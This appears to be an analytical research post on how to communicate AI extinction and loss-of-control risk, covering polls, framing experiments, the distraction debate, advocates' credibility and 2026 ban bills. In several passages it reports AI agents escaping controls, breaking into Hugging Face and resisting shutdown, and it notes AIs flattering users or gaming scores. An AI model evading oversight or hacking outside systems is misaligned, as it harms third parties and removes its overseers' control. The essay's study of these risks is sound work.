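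In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI as a lower priority than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Coleman and colleagues (2026) similarly found that Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, though they asked about extinction from any cause.

More recent polls show widespread worry about AI in general. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of Independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Someone who worries only about fake videos could give that answer, so we can't infer from the survey whether more people now agree with the extinction statement.

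The worry also seems closely tied to money. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which an elite uses new technology to tilt the system further in its favour. It found that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

The trend in fear of losing control of AI is unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues say various polls have found that about 60% of people are concerned about it, with little change over time. According to the forum post, the Seismic Foundation's survey found that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both could be true only if the polls asked different questions. The survey took place a year before the Hugging Face hack, so neither figure shows how people feel now.

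### Why people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the 2023 statement and why. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations by theme. One answer could contain several themes or none.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
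| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many people in the first group objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought climate change would kill us much sooner. Some of these people might have agreed with a statement without the comparison, because they could still think AI deserved attention.

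A warning about losing control would directly address only the second objection. Some people who rejected extinction were worried about other dangers, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. But those who said AI wouldn't cause extinction made up only 23% of the 31% who disagreed, so even if a milder warning persuaded all of them, which is unlikely, agreement would rise by only about seven percentage points.

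The milder warning would do little for people who thought other problems mattered more or that AI was not yet dangerous. It could do worse with those who thought AI would always obey its programmers, since they denied its central claim. One respondent couldn't see why people wouldn't just switch off the computer running a dangerous AI. A campaigner has to answer that objection to takeover whether they warn that everyone would die or that many would survive.

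People gave these explanations in 2023, and some are now outdated. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that humanity still existed 39 years later. People who said "not yet" might answer differently after hearing about the Hugging Face hack.

Rethink Priorities suggests that a more severe outcome may get more attention but that fewer people may believe it. Its survey can't measure the size of this effect because everyone read the same statement.

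### Fear of death or disbelief?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. On this view, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention and then drives people away.

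The study's own results fit this idea badly, because people were evidently willing to think about death when they could see how AI might cause it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death on a huge scale, did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did better still, even though focus-group participants kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots. The study also found that internet searches about AI and suicide far outnumbered those about AI and extinction.

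The second proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, but someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added each year will predict that it is only six times as large. People who make this mistake will find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic because its AIs improve so quickly.

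Some respondents told Rethink Priorities that AI was not yet a threat, which is consistent with this. But in the April 2023 poll, 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Many therefore accepted the most surprising part of the story without being very worried. Underestimating growth could explain why they thought the danger was far away, but not why they doubted that a smarter AI would kill anyone.

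The third reason is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. This fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other two reasons do. But messages about children also ranked second among people without children. Autonomous weapons made Britons see AI as a threat, though few of them have probably encountered one, and the Hugging Face story horrified people who had never heard of the incident.

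A simpler explanation is that most people find extinction unlikely. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of taking their job and a 1% chance of killing everyone could reasonably find the warning about jobs more compelling. The success of the Hugging Face story supports this explanation, because the story gave people evidence that AI could escape control but didn't make the outcome any less deadly. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and admit they have no direct experimental evidence that their proposed mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk.

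The best wording depends on why people reject the warning. Campaigners should say less about dying if reminders of death drive people away. But if people don't believe the warning, campaigners need better evidence and a clearer account of how a takeover could happen. In that case, milder wording would help only if people found the milder outcome easier to believe.

### What would people support?

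Campaigners also need to know what a warning makes people ask for. Trippenbach and colleagues want to begin with jobs and children because they think public pressure over everyday harms can lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. Such laws might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and make companies liable for harm. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians might stop at much smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

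The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger about harmful content on Instagram after the death of the teenager Molly Russell helped bring about the Act, which reached well beyond the original problem. But the Act still regulates the kind of company that caused the anger. A campaign about lost jobs could just as easily lead to retraining grants, which would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

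Campaigners who want moderate safety rules may not need the extinction message. In its first round, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

Warnings of extinction may do more to build support for a halt to development than for ordinary regulation. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause in some AI research. The link with support for ordinary regulation was weaker and less reliable. This is only a correlation, and people who already disliked AI might have been more inclined both to predict extinction and to support a pause. But it makes sense that people would need to fear a larger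 disaster before supporting a larger sacrifice. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown, so it has more reason to talk about extinction than a group that wants audits.

A warning about losing control could also build on a feeling that many people already have. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, a politically active segment labeled "Tech-Positive Urbanites" saw AI as part of a wider loss of control over their lives. Blue Rose Research found that 57% of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. But these people mostly feel they are losing control to companies and the rich. They might respond to a warning about disempowerment by demanding higher taxes on technology billionaires, which wouldn't stop an AI from taking power from everyone, including the billionaires.

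Different audiences will probably need different warnings. *UK Compass* divides the British public into six groups by how they think and feel about AI, and reports that a person's group predicts their response to messages better than any single demographic characteristic. A warning can have an unremarkable average score across the whole country but work very well on a small group, and that group may be enough to start a campaign.

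### A direct test

None of the results above compares a warning that everyone dies with one that humans permanently lose control while many people survive. Both can fall under "existential risk", so a low score for that theme could reflect doubts about extinction, doubts about takeover or both.

A survey experiment could separate them. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three outcomes after the same account of a takeover:

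- everyone dies
- humans lose control and about half of them die
- humans lose control but nearly everyone survives

Half of each group would read that superintelligence "will" lead to this outcome if anyone builds it, and the other half would read that it "could", which makes six groups. A seventh would read about lost jobs, and an eighth would read something unrelated to AI. The texts should be equally long and end with the same request. Each group should have several versions of its text so that one awkward sentence doesn't decide the result.

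The researchers would ask people whether they believed the warning and how worried they were, then give them a chance to act, such as by signing a petition or donating part of their study payment. They should offer two petitions, one for safety tests and one for a long ban on superintelligence, because a different warning might work best for each. They should also contact people again a month later to see how much of the effect lasted.

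If about 25% of people signed in one group, the researchers would need about 1,250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in another. Eight groups would require about 10,000 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Combining the "will" and "could" versions would give about 2,500 people for each outcome, enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points.

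Comparing the first two outcomes would be most useful, because the second is close to what Greenblatt expects on average. If warning of the second produced as many signatures as "everyone dies", people who share his forecast could state it plainly without losing support. If it produced far fewer, the answers about belief and worry would help explain why. People might have believed both warnings equally but found the deaths of half of humanity less alarming, or they might have found the more complicated story harder to believe.

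## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think warnings of extinction get far too much attention, even though such warnings may move the public less than warnings about lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That year Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed some of today's risks in *Scientific American*: wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers.

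Critics argue that talk of extinction draws limited attention and money away from present harms. A parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings, and a foundation has only so much to spend. Extinction is the most dramatic claim anyone can make about AI, so it tends to get the headlines. Talking about it also requires little of anyone today. A politician can look serious about AI by giving a speech about superintelligence, without making any company change the software it uses to reject job applicants. People who lose their work or go to jail because of a faulty face match often have little influence already, and they then get even less of a hearing. If the critics are right, talk of extinction could do harm even if the danger is real.

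The publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic revived the complaint. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon is sincere but thinks the urgent need is for laws against fraud, deepfakes, AI-generated images of child abuse and breaches of artists' copyright. He cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, for the view that claims about existential threats may obscure these dangers, intentionally or not.

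The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* adds that fear of AI that escapes control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Lavender was not misaligned in the sense that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because it did what its users wanted.

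### Three experiments

To test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about other harms, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

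The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in people's answers would come from the content rather than the writing.

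Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third experiment, people expected existential and immediate harms to have about the same impact, but they thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms and that those harms were more likely. Reading about existential threats did not reverse this order.

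The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5% threshold. They corrected for this, and the last column shows which results remained statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
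| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Ratings for six of the seven immediate risks rose among people who read existential headlines, though only one rise is significant after the correction. If the headlines distracted people from those risks, the ratings should have fallen. The significant rise doesn't show that fear of extinction in particular makes people worry about bias or lost jobs. The control group read nothing, so any alarming news about AI might have had the same effect.

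The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just misses statistical significance. People who had read about the end of humanity may have found biased software less important by comparison. The third experiment didn't reproduce the fall, and its figures imply that the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. But all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British, so existential headlines could still have this effect in Britain. Even in the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, so it isn't clear that they were less worried overall.

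*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also complains that Hoes announced the findings on social media with the phrase "sci-fi doom", though that wording makes it unlikely that she set out to defend warnings of extinction. Hoes herself draws a narrower conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

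Her wording fits the evidence better. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, which is very different from following the news for years. A person can also rate both extinction and fraud nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The researchers collected rankings in the first two experiments, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. A stricter test would have people divide a fixed sum between campaigns against present and future harms, after weeks of seeing one kind of story.

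Nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still calls the question contested. It treats the study as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts the study with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

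### Newspapers, parliaments and funders

The objection is most plausible when applied to the news media. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), almost every news website and cable show had covered the story by the end of September. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that anyone who says so is doing marketing for AI companies. Both claims are columnists' impressions rather than counts of articles.

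Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which existential risk was not among AI researchers' ten most common concerns. If the columnists are right about the coverage, the press gives extinction a larger share of attention than most researchers would.

A week full of stories about extinction doesn't show that stories about AI-enabled fraud would otherwise have filled the space, because stories about AI also compete with coverage of wars, elections and football.

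Policymakers have kept working on present harms. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that state lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The subjects ranged from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

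*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) says policymakers moved away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit, and approves because resources were limited and other problems were more urgent. But Brookings relied partly on its view that AI companies were "not very close" to a system that could threaten people, which it published a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

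The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 may be the objectors' best example. Three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects related to existential danger, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do the work, but it gave present harms less time at an event that heads of government attended.

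There is less evidence about funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. We can't judge the whole field from one recipient, and the foundation may have decided on the grant before the statement appeared. Still, the increase makes a sudden collapse in the field's funding less likely.

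None of these figures shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of the objection, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. Each of these causal claims could be false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. The evidence on the other side has the same problem. Bills about deepfakes could have become more common because deepfakes did, and there might have been even more bills without the talk of extinction.

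Someone could get closer to an answer by counting parliamentary questions, hearings and news stories about bias, fraud and lost work in the weeks before and after Coxon's thread. If those counts fell sharply while attention to extinction rose, and counts for other subjects did not fall, that would be real evidence of distraction.

### When one danger helps another

Attention to one danger can also spread to others. The Los Angeles Times column says warnings of doom distract from the environmental damage that data centres do. Big Technology predicts that the same warnings will help bring about pauses in data centre construction, because AI is already unpopular and politicians are looking for ways to act. Someone who wants fewer data centres to protect the local water supply could then benefit from the fear of extinction, even if they consider it absurd.

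People who fear extinction don't necessarily ignore smaller dangers. *From paperclips to bombs* measured which risks people discussed on LessWrong and found a clear shift towards tangible ones after the release of ChatGPT. Most writers there discussed the full range of risks, so the shift was not simply one group replacing another.

People have also cited present harms to argue against acting on future ones. In 2024, members of Congress lobbied against a California AI safety bill, citing harms such as workplace displacement. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this "bad-faith whataboutism", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which was aimed less at extinction than at practical disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. California's legislators had introduced more than 50 other AI bills that year, many about present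 harms. The Nation (2024) compares the critics' argument to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

Ball also thinks stories about AI that has "gone rogue" shift blame away from companies, which would be a problem even if attention weren't limited. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left its agents a route to the internet. Ball's criticism is fair for much of the reporting, but it doesn't apply to every warning of extinction. Coxon, for example, blamed OpenAI and Anthropic by name.

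### Would a milder warning avoid the objection?

Most people who make this objection would also make it against milder warnings. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* complains that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which mentions extinction only as the last of several concerns, was getting a great deal of press just as a deepfake video was disrupting Ireland's presidential election. In an interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, says that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines and talk of geopolitical rivalry push discrimination and the power of a few companies into the background. Both critics would object about as much to a warning that humans will lose control and half of them will die.

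A few critics object specifically to talk of extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that AI poses many real risks but says constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the institute's *Press Archives*. These critics might accept a warning about specific failures of control. But they reject the extinction message mainly because they think it is unfounded, and a false alarm would waste attention even if nothing else needed it.

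Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether the word "extinction" distracts more than "loss of control", because the researchers treated both as one kind of existential risk. The more dramatic message might take more attention from present harms. But when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which themes would move them to act, extinction came last, so it seems unlikely to have displaced people's concerns about jobs and children.

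The claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms therefore has little support. Talk of extinction can still take up time at a summit or space in a newspaper, but so can any warning about future AI that gets noticed. Whether that is bad depends on the size of the danger. If a safety inspector spends the morning on a school's wiring and has less time for its broken swings, parents can fairly call the wiring a distraction only if it was never likely to start a fire.

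## Does the extinction message cost its advocates credibility?

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI admitted that because of its bluntness it "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term", but thought a reputation for straight talking would help it more in the long run. Its critics think people who claim too much about extinction will lose the trust of officials and experts who might have acted on a more modest warning.

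### Why bluntness might work

MIRI gives three reasons for its approach. The first is that hardly anyone states the warning plainly in public, because many other organisations speak mildly and bargain for small gains, even though MIRI believes many of their staff privately agree with it. The second is that audiences are tired of managed political speech and can tell when someone is manipulating them. The third and most important is MIRI's belief that only the full warning could move governments to do something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown, since an official who has heard only that AI might help terrorists has no reason to go that far.

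MIRI also makes the smaller request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to halt dangerous work later. An official could agree to that while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, adds that if people act as if their belief were shameful, listeners will treat it that way. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

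Soares defines courage as naming what you think is the real problem, which he says you can do politely. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. His examples of courageous statements don't require anyone to say that everyone will die. One is that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and humanity shouldn't be running it. A commenter who rejects the book's title agrees that people should state their concerns without embarrassment, but would say only that the existential risk is real and that society should do more about it. Greenblatt could tell a senator just as plainly that a takeover would probably kill about half of us. So even if Soares is right about courage, his argument supports saying whatever you believe, not the extinction message in particular.

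Timid wording can also hurt credibility. Soares worries about people who fear superintelligence but talk to politicians only about bioweapons. If they come back a year later to say that we are all going to die, the politicians may wonder why nobody mentioned it before. Another commenter points out that many people distrust anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, because they have heard that argument so often. In the commenter's experience, sceptical blog readers think this is the whole case for AI safety and regard it as a dirty trick. Soares replies that people do a lot of damage when they retreat to this argument despite thinking the danger is substantial.

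### How a strong claim could lose trust

In an online discussion of MIRI's strategy, one critic argued that opponents will always attack the least believable thing an advocate says. If advocates say that everyone will certainly die, the debate moves from whether companies should build something they may not be able to control to whether anyone could know how it would end. Well-informed listeners conclude that nobody could, and then take the advocates less seriously on everything else, including their well-supported claims. The critic thought that admitting uncertainty would avoid this loss of credibility and still justify demanding proof of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence.

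A made-up example shows how both theories could be right. Suppose an official thinks a visiting adviser is 80% likely to be careful and 20% likely to be careless. A careful adviser says "everyone will die" if there is good evidence for it, and never otherwise. A careless one says it half the time, whatever the evidence. Before the meeting, the official thinks there is a 10% chance that good evidence exists.

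When the adviser then says that everyone will die, the official should raise the probability that good evidence of the danger exists to 50% and lower the probability that the adviser is careful to 44%. The table shows how the result changes with the official's starting opinion.

| Chance of good evidence, before | Chance of good evidence, after | Chance that the adviser is careful, after |
|---|---|---|
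| 1% | 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 30% | 79% | 71% |

An official who finds the idea absurd loses nearly all trust in the adviser and still doesn't believe the warning, while one who already half suspects it becomes fairly convinced and loses little trust. Real officials don't reason this neatly, but the example suggests that the same sentence could work well on one audience and badly on another, and that it helps to make the danger plausible before stating it in its strongest form.

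### Experts and reviewers

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of Mechanize react almost as the critics of bluntness predict. They reject both the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its way of arguing, which they call closer to theology than to science. They complain that the book relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, and that no observation of present AIs could prove its claims wrong. If a colleague brings cookies to the office, they write, the motive could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence. They conclude that the book's ideas are a poor basis for public policy.

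They agree, though, that it is concerning when AIs flatter users or find ways to score well without doing the task their developers intended. They also say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders without hearing their arguments.

A milder title would probably not have won them over, because they doubt that AIs trained with present methods would have alien aims. Their complaint about missing evidence applies to any forecast of a takeover, including one in which billions of people survive. They also have a stake in the matter because, as they note at the start, critics say their company's work endangers the world.

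Other reviewers, including Kraus and Neel Nanda, rejected the book's confidence but thought a much smaller chance of extinction would still be serious. One blogger who puts his estimate below 25% called the book impressive and would recommend it to ordinary readers as an introduction. He was more bothered by the fictional takeover in the middle, because each twist gives readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounds crazy.

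The same blogger thinks people quickly assume the danger is false because it isn't obviously real and, if it were, it would change everything, which would be inconvenient. He catches himself doing this with warnings about falling sperm counts. If he is right, people resist partly because of what the warning would require of them. A campaigner who says that half of humanity would die, and who also wants a worldwide ban, would meet much the same resistance as Yudkowsky and Soares.

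These reviewers are an unusual audience. They read a whole book and wrote thousands of words about it, and several already worried about AI. The reviews leave out people who saw the title and dismissed the book without reading it.

Soares offers the book's endorsements as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they could reach only through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most of the people they approached who work in AI declined to comment.

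Five out of seven is a surprisingly good result for such a stark book. But someone can endorse a book as important without believing its title, and people who dislike a book rarely write a blurb for it. The silence from people who work in AI is also hard to interpret. They know the subject best, so they may have found the claim unprovable, as critics of bluntness would predict. Or they may have worried about what their employers would think.

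### A bill that avoided the subject

California legislators had already tried a milder approach with SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Soares, the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. While friends of his were drafting it, he advised them to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it, but they didn't. One of them later took the veto as proof that Soares had been wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and talk of extinction would hardly have helped it.

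Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance had said it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary interference in a growing industry. He thinks the bill looked suspicious because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports.

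He concedes that the veto fits both interpretations. A commenter who posts as Buck asks who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, and doubts that the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have. Soares answers that he recalls expecting a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That trade is sensible for someone who thinks only drastic laws will help, but bad for someone like Buck, who thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of a takeover even though it fell far short of what he wanted.

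Buck also objects to speakers treating the danger as obvious when their listeners don't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and they lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" He learned this partly from a blogger who criticised one of Buck's talks for the same fault. He tries to signal which of his claims are easy to accept, like the claim that AI matters enormously, and which are harder, like the claim that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agrees that speakers should pay attention to what their listeners believe.

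### What British politicians signed

The most detailed account of politicians hearing about extinction is Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, and between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, nearly all to politicians in person rather than to their staff. She asked the politicians to sign a short public statement that begins with the risk of extinction. When ControlAI first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 politicians from across the parties had signed it.

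By May 2026, 125 politicians had backed ControlAI's campaign, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the politicians it met who had not already backed it, about 48.5% signed afterwards. The campaign gained roughly 94 signatures a year, about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

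These figures are good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't frighten most politicians away. They are much weaker evidence of how politicians react to the claim that everyone will die, because that claim isn't in the statement they signed. A politician who put the chance of extinction at 2% could agree with the whole statement. In it, the signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They also ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

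García Martínez also found that it mattered who made the claim. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she writes that if she says AI poses an extinction risk, the politician is likely to ask "How so?", and she lacks the authority to answer convincingly on her own. If she instead quotes the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of signatories, the politician scans the names and starts to take the subject seriously. When some object that the heads of AI companies are exaggerating to attract investors, she points to scientists such as Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions.

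Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite that list in support of their full claim, since most of the people on it have never said that everyone will die. García Martínez is also wary of sounding too sure. She thinks confidence carries little weight in Parliament because so many people are trying to influence politicians, and she advises campaigners to be open about how certain they are of each claim.

The message wasn't the only thing that helped the campaign. After 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and constituents wrote in. Some of the later signatures may therefore reflect trust in a fellow MP more than trust in the warning. García Martínez adds that deepfakes and the speed of AI development were making politicians more receptive anyway. Nobody gave a comparison group the same briefing without the word "extinction", so a milder text might have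 collected more signatures or fewer.

The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. García Martínez warns that British politicians are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so she counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments. ControlAI has also mostly reached people without much power. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

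MIRI feared that politicians would stop inviting it, but that has not happened everywhere. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* recounts that MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified at hearings on AI in the Canadian Parliament. Politicians in the United States were more cautious. Soares wrote in mid-2025 that some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would yet endorse it in public.

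### After the incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent cases of AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaping controls or breaking into outside systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a similar aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

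Some politicians were worried before the incidents became public, including those who had signed ControlAI's statement. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) records that a congressional subcommittee's discussion of AI in April also turned to existential fears. The incidents seem to have moved worried politicians from signing a statement to writing laws, though ControlAI also helped by lobbying for years and drafting the British bill.

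Buck argued in 2025 that politicians were becoming more receptive almost entirely because AI was becoming more capable. Soares gave more credit to people who had spoken bluntly for years, but he agreed that stories of AIs cheating or resisting shutdown were contributing at least as much as the new capabilities. The events of 2026 fit Buck's explanation and Soares's point about the stories well, but they give less support to the idea that particular wording changed minds.

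The incidents made loss of control believable, but they gave no new reason to think that a takeover would kill everyone, and neither bill depends on that claim. Sobel's bill defines a superintelligence as an AI that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). Sanders's bill would prohibit systems able to overthrow human governments. So when a group that campaigns against extinction had to write a law, it described something much closer to disempowerment. This may be partly because a court could judge whether an AI can defy the authorities, but nobody could prove in advance that it would kill every human.

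Warnings from inside the AI companies reached politicians in the same weeks, so the two influences are hard to separate. After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted that AI could kill all humans, the Labour MP Darren Jones called on the United Nations to intervene. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Jones wanted governments to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine, so his position evidently didn't depend on trusting the people who gave them.

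Neither bill has much chance so far. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. MPs are due to debate the bill on 13 November, and Mondaq thinks it is unlikely to get much further without the government's support. The government's refusal is weak evidence about the advocates' credibility, because a politician can believe the warning and still reject the ban.

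The message has also given opponents something to mock. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, sums it up as a claim that AI will kill us all unless we hand control of it to the government. It compares "AI Doomerism" with the "global warming craze" and attacks ControlAI for taking money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Critics of bluntness predicted this kind of ridicule. But RedState's main complaints are about socialism, world government and hidden funders, and Sanders would probably have attracted those even if his bill had never mentioned death.

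### Do the public trust the people who say it?

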